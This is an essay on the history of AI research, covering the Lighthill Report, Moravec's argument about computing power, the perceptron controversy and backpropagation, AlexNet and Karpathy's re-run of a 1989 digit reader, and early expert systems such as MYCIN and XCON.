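Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. The council was getting more and more applications for AI grants, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. Lighthill spent two months reading and writing to researchers. The council published his survey with several responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and British academics' confidence in the field did not recover for almost a decade.

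Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had the effect of "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He found the performance of general problem-solving programs on actual problems "always" disappointing. The programs that worked had a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject built into them, which he thought undercut the idea of a general method. He reported that most of those who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, a system that could organise a large body of knowledge for itself.

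That forecast held, but the diagnosis covers less than he suggested. The explosion explains why a faster computer hardly helps a program that searches blindly, but not why robots had trouble seeing. Lighthill himself mentions the large amount of computer time they needed to tell everyday objects apart, and lists limited computer power among the reasons they were confined to a "table-top world" of coloured blocks. Finding the edges in a picture takes a large but fixed number of calculations, so a machine a thousand times faster can process a thousand times as many pictures in the same time.

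John McCarthy of Stanford answered Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. He thought the real difficulty was representation, which means finding a form in which a program can store and use facts about the world. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used no AI. McCarthy pointed out that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway that was guaranteed clear, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would be a different problem.

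McCarthy wrote that every so often somebody invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the specific knowledge a person would have. He conceded that the inventors of GPS had believed this of their program and published predictions based on that belief, and that "regrettably they were mistaken". He still thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually. This is the missing-principle explanation of stalled progress. McCarthy couldn't say what the principle was, and he later estimated that finding it would take "1.7 Einsteins".

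McCarthy also reported that most researchers wanted more progress on representation before they tried to make machines acquire knowledge on their own. Neural networks later acquired knowledge without researchers first settling how to represent it, because they develop their own representations as they train.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Hans Moravec, one of McCarthy's students, came to a very different conclusion. In the early 1970s he was writing programs at Stanford that judged depth by comparing two camera images. The laboratory's computer was much too slow to do even this as fast as an eye does. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the orthodox view, which McCarthy shared, was that existing computers were sufficient and only the theory was lacking.

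Moravec claimed that AI had never really tried faster computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet the power available to an AI program "barely budged from 1 MIPS" (million instructions per second). He wrote that the field "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years.

| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
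|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The price of one MIPS fell several thousandfold, and nearly all of the gain went into the desktop machines that Brooks described. A million dollars bought one PDP-10 in the 1970s and a hundred workstations ten years later, and researchers were glad not to wait for a turn. Tight budgets also favored small machines. By Moravec's account, military support for research fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and when money returned in the early 1980s there were more groups to divide it. Habit also contributed,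 as did a "lingering opinion" that the early machines ought to have been powerful enough. The main exceptions were a few rich or glamorous applications, such as oil exploration, intelligence gathering and computer chess.

Useful machines could hardly get much cheaper, so after 1990 the gains went into speed. The computing power available to one program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. Programs began to read print, and robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, drove cross-country.

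Moravec's strongest evidence comes from cases in which the method already existed but was too slow. Programs running at 10 MIPS could pick out objects in a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour, which made them useless for a working robot. With a thousand times the computing power, the same robot could do a job. Speed also mattered in theorem proving, where Lighthill had thought it would make little difference. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS it would have taken almost five years, and no laboratory would have given up its PDP-10 for that long.

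This account does not explain GPS's failure, however. The full hundred-thousandfold increase in computing power would have let GPS search only five steps deeper in a problem with ten choices at each step. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who commented on Moravec's paper, noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had boasted of how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and that little came of it. More power helped programs whose work grew in proportion to the task, and especially programs that learned. Moravec wrote that at 1 MIPS the best results came from careful hand-crafting, while programs at 100 MIPS had so many settings that a learning procedure adjusted them better than an "overburdened" programmer could.

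### Hanson's questions

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer AI progress was supposed to depend on. If it depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing nearly all researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the most powerful machine that any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

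In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical fitting his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He tried half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors were slow to exchange data. His desktop workstation gave him 20. He said other laboratories had the same experience and their machines stood mostly idle. This is one man's account of one program, but it explains how a laboratory could own a powerful computer and get little use out of it.

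Moravec used a small model to argue against dismissing researchers. Suppose human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a workstation has 100, and a dollar buys twice as much power every year. A thousand researchers with a workstation each must wait 20 years, since 20 doublings make a factor of about a million. If ten researchers get a supercomputer each, they have enough power in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He argued that discoveries depend partly on luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

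With that answer he gave up the simple form of his theory, because progress now depended on both computing power and the number of attempts. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete until it specified how many attempts AI needs and what each one costs. He added that without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

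Hanson also asked why progress should follow the speed of computers on the problems many AI researchers had chosen, which they thought were limited by how much a program knew. They had avoided vision, speech and handwriting because they thought computer power was the limit there. Moravec replied that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He said that what lay underneath would take trillions of operations a second and also "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether faster computers would supply the knowledge, Moravec said that other bottlenecks might appear in extreme cases but that power was the "pacing factor" for now.

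Neither of them considered that a program might pick up the knowledge from text, as language models later did. That training takes an enormous amount of computing, so the researchers who named knowledge as the obstacle were right, and so was Moravec, who named computing power.

Moravec attributes to McCarthy the opposing view, that the hardware had been adequate all along. Dreyfus reports Minsky's belief that a million or ten million facts might be enough, which fits this view because storing that many facts does not require a supercomputer. But the machines of the time were far too slow and had far too little memory for the methods that eventually worked. A small language model with a billion weights does about two billion calculations for each word or piece of a word that it produces. A 1-MIPS computer would need more than half an hour for each one, and the weights would fill the memory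 of about a thousand medium-sized computers of 1980. A far more efficient program may exist, and McCarthy was in effect waiting for it, but nobody has found one.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a figure for how much power would be enough, and he took it from the eye. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue whose function scientists understand fairly well, and robot builders had written programs that do much the same thing. He reasoned as follows:

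1. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each reports on an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina does this about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or a hundred trillion instructions a second.

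The first two steps are reasonable. The third assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, and Moravec's only argument for this was that evolution would tend to get the most out of every bit of tissue. Anders Sandberg, who commented in the same exchange as Hanson, preferred to count neurons. By that measure the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but his ratio gives a lower figure than Moravec's, between one million and ten million MIPS. He made another estimate from the signals between groups of cells in the cortex, and got ten billion MIPS.

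Moravec also revised his own estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1974 he put it at a trillion operations a second, which his colleagues found horribly pessimistic. In the mid-1980s he raised it to ten trillion, using the retina and a count of neurons, and in the 1990s he used volume instead of neurons and reached a hundred trillion. The estimates in this debate run from one million to ten billion MIPS, but when computers double in power every year or two, a ten-thousandfold increase takes only 13 to 27 years. Even the lowest estimate was a million times the computing power an AI program had in 1990.

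### The forecast and 2026

In 1998, Moravec predicted from the falling price of computing that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He thought machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He wrote that many experienced researchers scoffed and considered a few centuries more believable.

The hardware arrived on time. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2025 at $1,999, roughly what $1,000 was worth in 1998. It does about a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second, which matches Moravec's figure if one operation counts as one instruction. But the card reaches this speed only by doing the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, and the computer's main processor is hundreds of times slower at ordinary instructions. Moravec also thought that the brain would need 100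 million megabytes of memory, in keeping with the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS that computers had followed for decades. The card has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly one three-thousandth of that amount.

Moravec was broadly right about the AI, too, and much closer than those who expected it to take centuries. Programs now converse on almost any subject, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. But the best of them run in data centres, and no home computer could have produced them. Training a large language model takes something like 10^25 operations, which would take a machine with 100 million MIPS more than 3,000 years. Moravec foresaw, though not at this scale, that "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots, would do the learning and then copy the results into cheap machines.

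Hans Moravec was mistaken about how AI would develop. He expected it to repeat the evolution of animals, with robots that moved and saw about as well as a lizard by 2010 and more advanced ones after that, and he thought neural networks were a poor way to control them. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers could match people at conversation by the mid-2020s, but they still mostly fall short in hand-eye coordination, the problem closest to the one that had first persuaded him computers were too slow. A household robot in 2026 has far more computing power than a lizard but cannot clear a table as reliably as a person.

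## Neural networks, 1969 to 2012

Neural networks are about as old as the General Problem Solver, and they later did much of what hand-written rules could not. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, presented the perceptron, a learning machine funded by the US Navy. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his forecast that it would be "the first device to think as the human brain". Research on neural networks stalled twice, from the mid-1960s to 1986 and from the mid-1990s to 2012. The two stalls had different causes, but many people took both as evidence against neural networks in general.

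*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the machine that Rosenblatt built. Its "retina" was a square of 400 light sensors. Fixed connections carried signals from the sensors to 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 sensors. The association units sent signals to eight output units, and training could change only the weights on these last connections. An output unit added up its weighted signals and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. When it gave a wrong answer during training, a simple rule adjusted the weights toward the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do a task, this rule would find one after a finite number of corrections. This result, known as the perceptron convergence theorem, does not establish whether suitable weights exist for a given task.

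### Exclusive-or

For some very simple tasks they don't. Consider an output unit with only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, and it fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than t. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function "and". For exclusive-or, it has to fire when exactly one input is on. This sets four conditions:

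1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so 0 ≤ t.
2. With only the first input on, it must fire, so w₁ > t.
3. With only the second input on, it must fire, so w₂ > t.
4. With both inputs on, it must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Conditions 2 and 3 make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. By condition 1, t is zero or more, so 2t is at least t, and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. Condition 4 requires the opposite. No weights meet all four conditions, so neither longer training nor a faster computer would help.

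Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends the output unit a signal of −2. The output unit also receives each input directly with a weight of 1, and its threshold is 0.5. One active input gives a total of 1, so the output unit fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't.

Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks years before 1969. In a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them. He reported that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the middle layers. Training examples give the correct output for the whole network, but not for each unit in the middle layers.

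### What the 1969 book proved

Rosenblatt's machine could compute exclusive-or if one of its association units happened to be connected to both inputs. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, therefore asked how much of the retina each association unit needs to cover. The design was attractive because each unit could process a small part of the picture, and a simple weighted vote could combine the units' outputs. This is impossible for some patterns. One example is parity, whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, which for two sensors is the same as exclusive-or. To compute parity, at least one association unit has to be connected to the whole retina.

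Another of their theorems concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose that each association unit receives input from only a small circle of the retina. Take a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a change at either end alone would join the pieces, but both changes together would leave two pieces. No unit receives input from both ends. Each change alone has to raise the output unit's total above the threshold. When both changes are present, the total rises by both amounts, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. The argument is the same as the one about exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

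Minsky and Papert also thought the convergence theorem showed less than it seemed to. A machine that tried every possible setting of its weights would eventually find a correct one, so the question was how fast a perceptron learned. For some patterns, the training time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

These theorems apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. The book discusses networks with more layers only in a short passage near the end, which Olazaran reproduces. In it, Minsky and Papert stated "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. They had no proof that a powerful convergence theorem for such networks would never be found, and they allowed that somebody might discover one.

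Readers conflated the theorems with the guess. Geoffrey Hinton, who became the best-known advocate of neural networks, started as a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972. In an interview about those years (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he recalls that nearly everyone there told him he was wasting his time because Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks were nonsense. Papert complained in 1988 that researchers in symbolic AI had used the book "as a proof that neural nets were universally bad". The book's tone had made that reading easy, since Minsky and Papert dismiss most of the writing on perceptrons in their introduction as "without scientific value".

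### Whether the book caused the decline

In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". The dates that Olazaran collected don't support this claim, because two of the three American groups that led the field had left it by 1966.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had a good rule for training one layer, but Widrow told Olazaran that when they worked on extending it to two, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". At about the same time, they found that the one-layer rule worked very well in antennas that tuned out jamming signals, so they moved to that instead. Others later used the rule to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. At the Stanford Research Institute, a group building a neural network machine called Minos was running out of money and could not train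 a second layer either. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language of symbolic AI and went on to build a mobile robot, Shakey.

Rosenblatt never gave up, but he couldn't get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who handled such grants at the Office of Naval Research, said that Rosenblatt had this problem well before the book came out. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA, which could offer millions, had chosen symbolic AI. A Cornell colleague instead remembered Rosenblatt receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, Congress's restriction on military research, took effect with the 1970 budget. In neither account did the book cause his funding problems. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

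The book's arguments may still have had an effect before 1969. Minsky had been making them in public debates with Rosenblatt since the late 1950s, and he was a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute. Olazaran calls the book the "last push" in a controversy that was already nearly over. He argues that the theorems didn't compel anyone to abandon neural networks, and that symbolic AI won because it had the funding agencies and the digital computer on its side. In 1970 Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the theorems, reasonably, that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not do so.

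But Olazaran's interviews point to a simpler explanation than the one he prefers. Widrow and the researchers at the Stanford Research Institute all said they had been unable to train more than one layer, and Widrow gave this as his reason for stopping. Charles Rosen, one of the leaders of the Minos project, called it the "most critical" problem and said everybody was aware of it. So the book probably prolonged a decline that it had not started. By 1972 a student who wanted to work on the unsolved problem had to defend himself against people who thought it had been settled mathematically.

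### Backpropagation

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers. Its first requirement is units whose output changes gradually with their input. A perceptron's output is either 0 or 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the weight. With gradual outputs, one can calculate how much the network's final output would change if any given weight changed slightly.

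A simple network might have one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit passes on its total if the total is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. If the input is 2 and the connections into the hidden units have weights of 0.5 and 1, the hidden units produce 1 and 2. The connections out of them have weights of 3 and −1, so the output is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1.

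The next step is to work backwards from the output. A small increase in the first outgoing weight raises the output by 1 times that increase, because the first hidden unit produces 1. For the second outgoing weight, the factor is 2. The calculation for the incoming weights reuses the outgoing ones. Increasing the first incoming weight changes the first hidden unit by a factor of 2 (the input), which changes the output by a further factor of 3 (the first outgoing weight), for a total factor of 6. For the second incoming weight, the factor is 2 × −1 = −2, so that weight has to go down. Each weight then changes by its factor times the error of 1, times a small step size, here 0.01.

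| Weight | Before | Effect on the output | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into first hidden unit | 0.50 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Into second hidden unit | 1.00 | −2 | 0.98 |
| Out of first hidden unit | 3.00 | 1 | 3.01 |
| Out of second hidden unit | −1.00 | 2 | −0.98 |

With the new weights, the hidden units produce 1.12 and 1.96, and the output is 3.01 × 1.12 − 0.98 × 1.96, or about 1.45. One step has moved the output almost halfway from 1 to 2, and nobody had to specify what the hidden units should do. In a deeper network, the same multiplication continues back through every layer. A single backward pass gives the effect of every weight, while testing each weight separately would take as many runs as there are weights.

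Backpropagation has no guarantee like the one Rosenblatt had for a single layer. In the interview with Galanos and Hinton, Hinton says that Minsky and Papert were looking for an algorithm that was certain to find the answer, and that nobody ever found one. Backpropagation only finds pretty good solutions. Networks with more layers still turned out to be very productive without the theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for in their book.

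The first stall is therefore good evidence for the missing-principle explanation. Researchers had said in the 1960s that they lacked a way to train hidden layers, and progress resumed when they got one. Size had not made up for the lack, since Minsky and Papert reported that making perceptrons larger and running them longer usually helped little. But the principle was a simple application of the chain rule, which students learn in their first calculus course, and Paul Werbos had described the method in a 1974 doctoral thesis. Hinton's group tried it in the early 1980s, got poor results on its first problem and dropped it for several years. If more people had worked on neural networks in the 1970s, someone might well have made it work sooner.

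Slow computers were a lesser obstacle at this stage. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten digits. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, according to Karpathy (2022), who later re-ran the experiment. The workstation was rated at about 10 MIPS, perhaps ten times the speed of a 1970s PDP-10, so a PDP-10 would have needed about a month. A run that long was possible, but researchers seldom had a computer to themselves. Hinton remembers about forty researchers at Edinburgh sharing a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory.

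### The second stall

The machines that read bank cheques in the 1990s used LeCun's networks, but these networks did poorly on larger and more varied pictures. In principle, deep networks could do more than shallow ones, but they were hard to train and often did no better. Researchers turned to the support vector machine, which chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes and classifies a new case by comparing it with selected training examples. It needed less skill to use, gave the same result every time and had a much better mathematical theory behind it. But it has only one layer of adjustable weights, so it can't learn intermediate features.

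Neural networks became unfashionable again. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun calls this a "black period" in which people mocked the subject, and he stopped working on it from 1996 to 2002. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how its author, a journalist, took a Princeton course on AI in 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater.

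Researchers had several explanations for the failure, including local minima. Training moves the weights step by step in whatever direction reduces the error, so it can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the error, even though a much lower error is possible elsewhere. Researchers were sure this happened to neural networks, but Hinton tells Galanos that they never checked. They could have examined a network that had stopped improving to see whether the error rose in every direction. The network might instead have been on a plateau, or at a saddle point, where some directions still reduce the error.

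Others objected to the lack of theory. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs department where LeCun worked, bet that by 2000 people would understand mathematically why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading figure behind support vector machines, took the other side and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Jackel lost the first bet because the theory had not arrived by 2000, and Vapnik lost the second because people were still using the networks in 2005, even without it.

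A third worry was that the networks had too many weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A program with more weights than examples can memorise the examples and then fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting. Overfitting is a real danger, but the rule of thumb people drew from it was too strict. LeCun's 1989 network had 9,760 weights and 7,291 training images, or about 1.3 weights per image. AlexNet, the network that ended the stall, had more than forty per image.

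### Hinton's retrospective

Hinton later blamed practical failings, and he has given at least two lists of them. One is in a recorded lecture on the history of backpropagation, and another is in Gao's slides, *A brief history of deep learning*.

| | Hinton's recorded lecture | Hinton's list in Gao's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Hundreds of times too small | Thousands of times too small |
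| Computers | Thousands of times too slow | Millions of times too slow |
| Initial weights | Typically too small | Set "in a stupid way" |
| Non-linearity | Not listed | The wrong type |

The versions differ by a factor of ten for data and a thousand for computers, but both can be roughly right, depending on what is compared. The ImageNet contest that AlexNet won used about 190 times as many pictures as LeCun had in 1989, and the full ImageNet collection had about 1,900 times as many. AlexNet's two graphics cards could together do about three trillion operations a second, which is about 6,000 times the 500 MIPS that Moravec gave for 1998 and three million times the 1 MIPS he gave for 1990.

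The last two items on the list are related. A non-linearity is the function that turns a unit's total input into its output. The usual choice was an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by this slope at every layer, so with weights of about 1, the correction shrinks at least fourfold each time. At most about a thousandth of it is left after five layers and a millionth after ten, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Smaller initial weights make this worse. The function in the worked example, the rectified linear unit, has a slope of exactly 1 whenever the unit is active, so the correction passes through at full size.

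Gao credits a 2006 paper by Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh with showing that backpropagation works in deep networks if the initial weights are well chosen. They obtained those weights by first training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. Later researchers found that they could mostly skip this step if they used rectified linear units and had plenty of labelled data.

Hinton's account attributes the second stall partly to method, as well as to data and computing power, since half the items in the longer list are changes of method. These changes are small, though, and similar to the wrong parameters that Brooks had thought an unlikely explanation. Hinton also had an interest in this account, because it implied that he had been right about neural networks all along. The events of 2012 are better evidence than his account.

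### ImageNet and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li, a specialist in computer vision, began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. It had 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories, compared with 9,000 pictures in 101 categories in her previous collection. Li and a student calculated that labelling the pictures with the help of undergraduates would take more than 18 years. They did it in two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and had three people look at every picture. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she later said that "people did not believe in data".

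For two years the sceptics seemed right. Li turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest with 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. According to Understanding AI, the first winner was only slightly better than earlier work elsewhere, and the second barely improved on the first. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms.

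In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a neural network, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and it counted as an error if none was right. Gao gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3 per cent and the runner-up's as 26.2 per cent. The following year almost every entrant used neural networks. IEEE Spectrum reports that by 2017 many had an error rate of about 5 per cent.

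AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type that LeCun had used for digits, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. If it learns to detect a feature on the left, it can also detect that feature on the right. Rosenblatt's perceptron, by contrast, classified pictures by how much they overlapped, and it could not connect a square on one side of its retina with a square on the other. Minsky and Papert had insisted that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", and convolution is an example of such structure. To that extent, the design of the network that ended the second stall was consistent with their criticism of the first generation.

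AlexNet, in 2012, had a similar structure to a network that LeCun described in 1998. The main difference was size. LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Its training ran on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold for video games, and took five to six days. Understanding AI estimates that the cards made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. At even a hundredth of the speed, it would have taken about a year and a half.

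The ImageNet contest comes close to an experiment. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 trained support vector machines on about as many pictures as AlexNet used in 2012, with little benefit, so more data was not enough by itself. Neural networks were not enough by themselves either, since they had existed throughout the stall without the data or the graphics cards. The contest can't show how much each ingredient contributed, because AlexNet used all three at once.

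### Re-running a 1989 experiment

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at the carmaker Tesla, tried to separate the ingredients of progress on a small scale. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader and asked how much better it could have been with the knowledge gained in the following 33 years.

The original network had learned from 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square, in 23 passes through the set. It misread 5.00 per cent of 2,007 new digits. The 1989 images appear to be lost, so Karpathy randomly picked the same number from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them. He also guessed some details that the 1989 paper left out. His version had an error rate of 4.09 per cent. It trained in about 90 seconds on the processor of a fanless laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the original, which took three days.

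He then added modern methods one after another, keeping the data and the basic network the same. He started with a newer formula for scoring errors during training. With it, the network got every training image right but did slightly worse on new ones, which is overfitting. He then switched to Adam, a more recent rule for adjusting the weights, and randomly shifted the training images by up to one pixel to add variety. Finally, he added dropout, which randomly turns off some of the units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them, and changed the non-linearity to rectified linear units. In a separate test, he went back to the reproduction and gave it 50,000 training images.

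| Version | Training images | Error on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| with newer error formula | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| and Adam | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| and shifted images | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| and dropout with rectified linear units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Reproduction with more data only | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All modern methods and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

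The modern methods alone cut the error by 61 per cent, more data alone cut it by 33 per cent, and both together cut it by 69 per cent. Adding the data after the methods removes 21 per cent of the remaining error, while adding the methods after the data removes 54 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal proportional cuts as equal, the methods account for between 66 and 80 per cent of the improvement, depending on which is added first. On this task, the methods mattered more than the data, and a faster computer by itself only produced the same result sooner.

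These figures don't cleanly separate the effects of methods, data and computing power. The largest single reduction in error, from 3.59 to 2.19 per cent, came from shifting the images, which is a way of getting more out of scarce data. The modern methods and the extra data also required more computing power. The modern methods needed almost four times as much training, which Karpathy puts at nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. The run with more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times as many presentations as the original, so it would have taken roughly three months on that machine. People also find methods like these by trial and error, and Karpathy could see the result of a change within minutes, while LeCun had to wait three days.

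Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. The last gain from extra data was eight fewer mistakes on 2,007 test digits, which could easily be chance. Karpathy judged every change by its score on those same digits, which tends to make the changes he kept look better than they are.

Above all, a network with fewer than 10,000 weights is too small to test Hinton's main claims. Changing the non-linearity alone gave Karpathy no substantial gain, but this network has only four layers, and the S-shaped curve does harm by shrinking the correction, which gets worse with depth. He had no use for several other inventions of those 33 years because they help only in much larger networks. The network was so small that his code ran more slowly on a modern graphics processor than on the laptop. Neural networks could already read digits in 1989, and the stall was in recognising ordinary objects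 in ordinary photographs. The only network that succeeded at that had about 6,000 times as many weights as LeCun's. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at an error of about 1.5 per cent on the original amount of data, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

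## Expert systems, 1980 to the 1990s

While neural networks were out of favour, most AI researchers worked on programs that used knowledge people had entered by hand. They had learned from the General Problem Solver that clever search was not enough. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of the field's first twenty years. Expert systems, each limited to one narrow subject such as blood infections, turned AI into an industry in the early 1980s, but most of it had disappeared within about ten years.

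### How an expert system works

An expert system consists of a set of rules and an inference engine, the program that applies them. Each rule has a condition and an action. Three invented rules for a car that won't start might be:

1. If the headlights do not come on, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then it is worn out.
3. If the battery is worn out, then recommend a new one.

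Suppose the user enters two facts, that the headlights do not come on and that the battery is six years old. The inference engine compares the rules with the facts. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "the battery is flat" to the facts. Rule 2 then matches and adds "the battery is worn out", and rule 3 produces the recommendation. If the user wants a reason, the program can print the rules it used. A programmer can add a fourth rule without rewriting the first three.

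Now suppose a lorry has hit the car and smashed its headlights. They do not come on, so the program again recommends a new battery. Any driver would notice the mistake, but none of the rules covers collisions. Somebody could add "and the headlights are intact" to rule 1, but that still leaves burnt-out bulbs, loose cables and stolen batteries. The program gives the same advice in each case until somebody has thought of that case, as Dreyfus would have expected from his horse race example.

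MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists on the cases it was built for. But McCarthy (1984) reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that when a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before then. The program had entries for bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not for death. McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no warning when a case fell outside it. He thought that they lacked common sense, and that nobody yet knew how to express common sense formally.

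Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, drafted rules from the answers, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program got a case wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, who led this work at Stanford, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

### The boom

The best-known expert system processed orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked every order, which delayed deliveries, and attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed. In 1979 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon and several associates wrote R1, which DEC called XCON. It added any missing components to each order and worked out where everything should go in the cabinets.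 Polit's *R1 and Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, reports that the program had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later.

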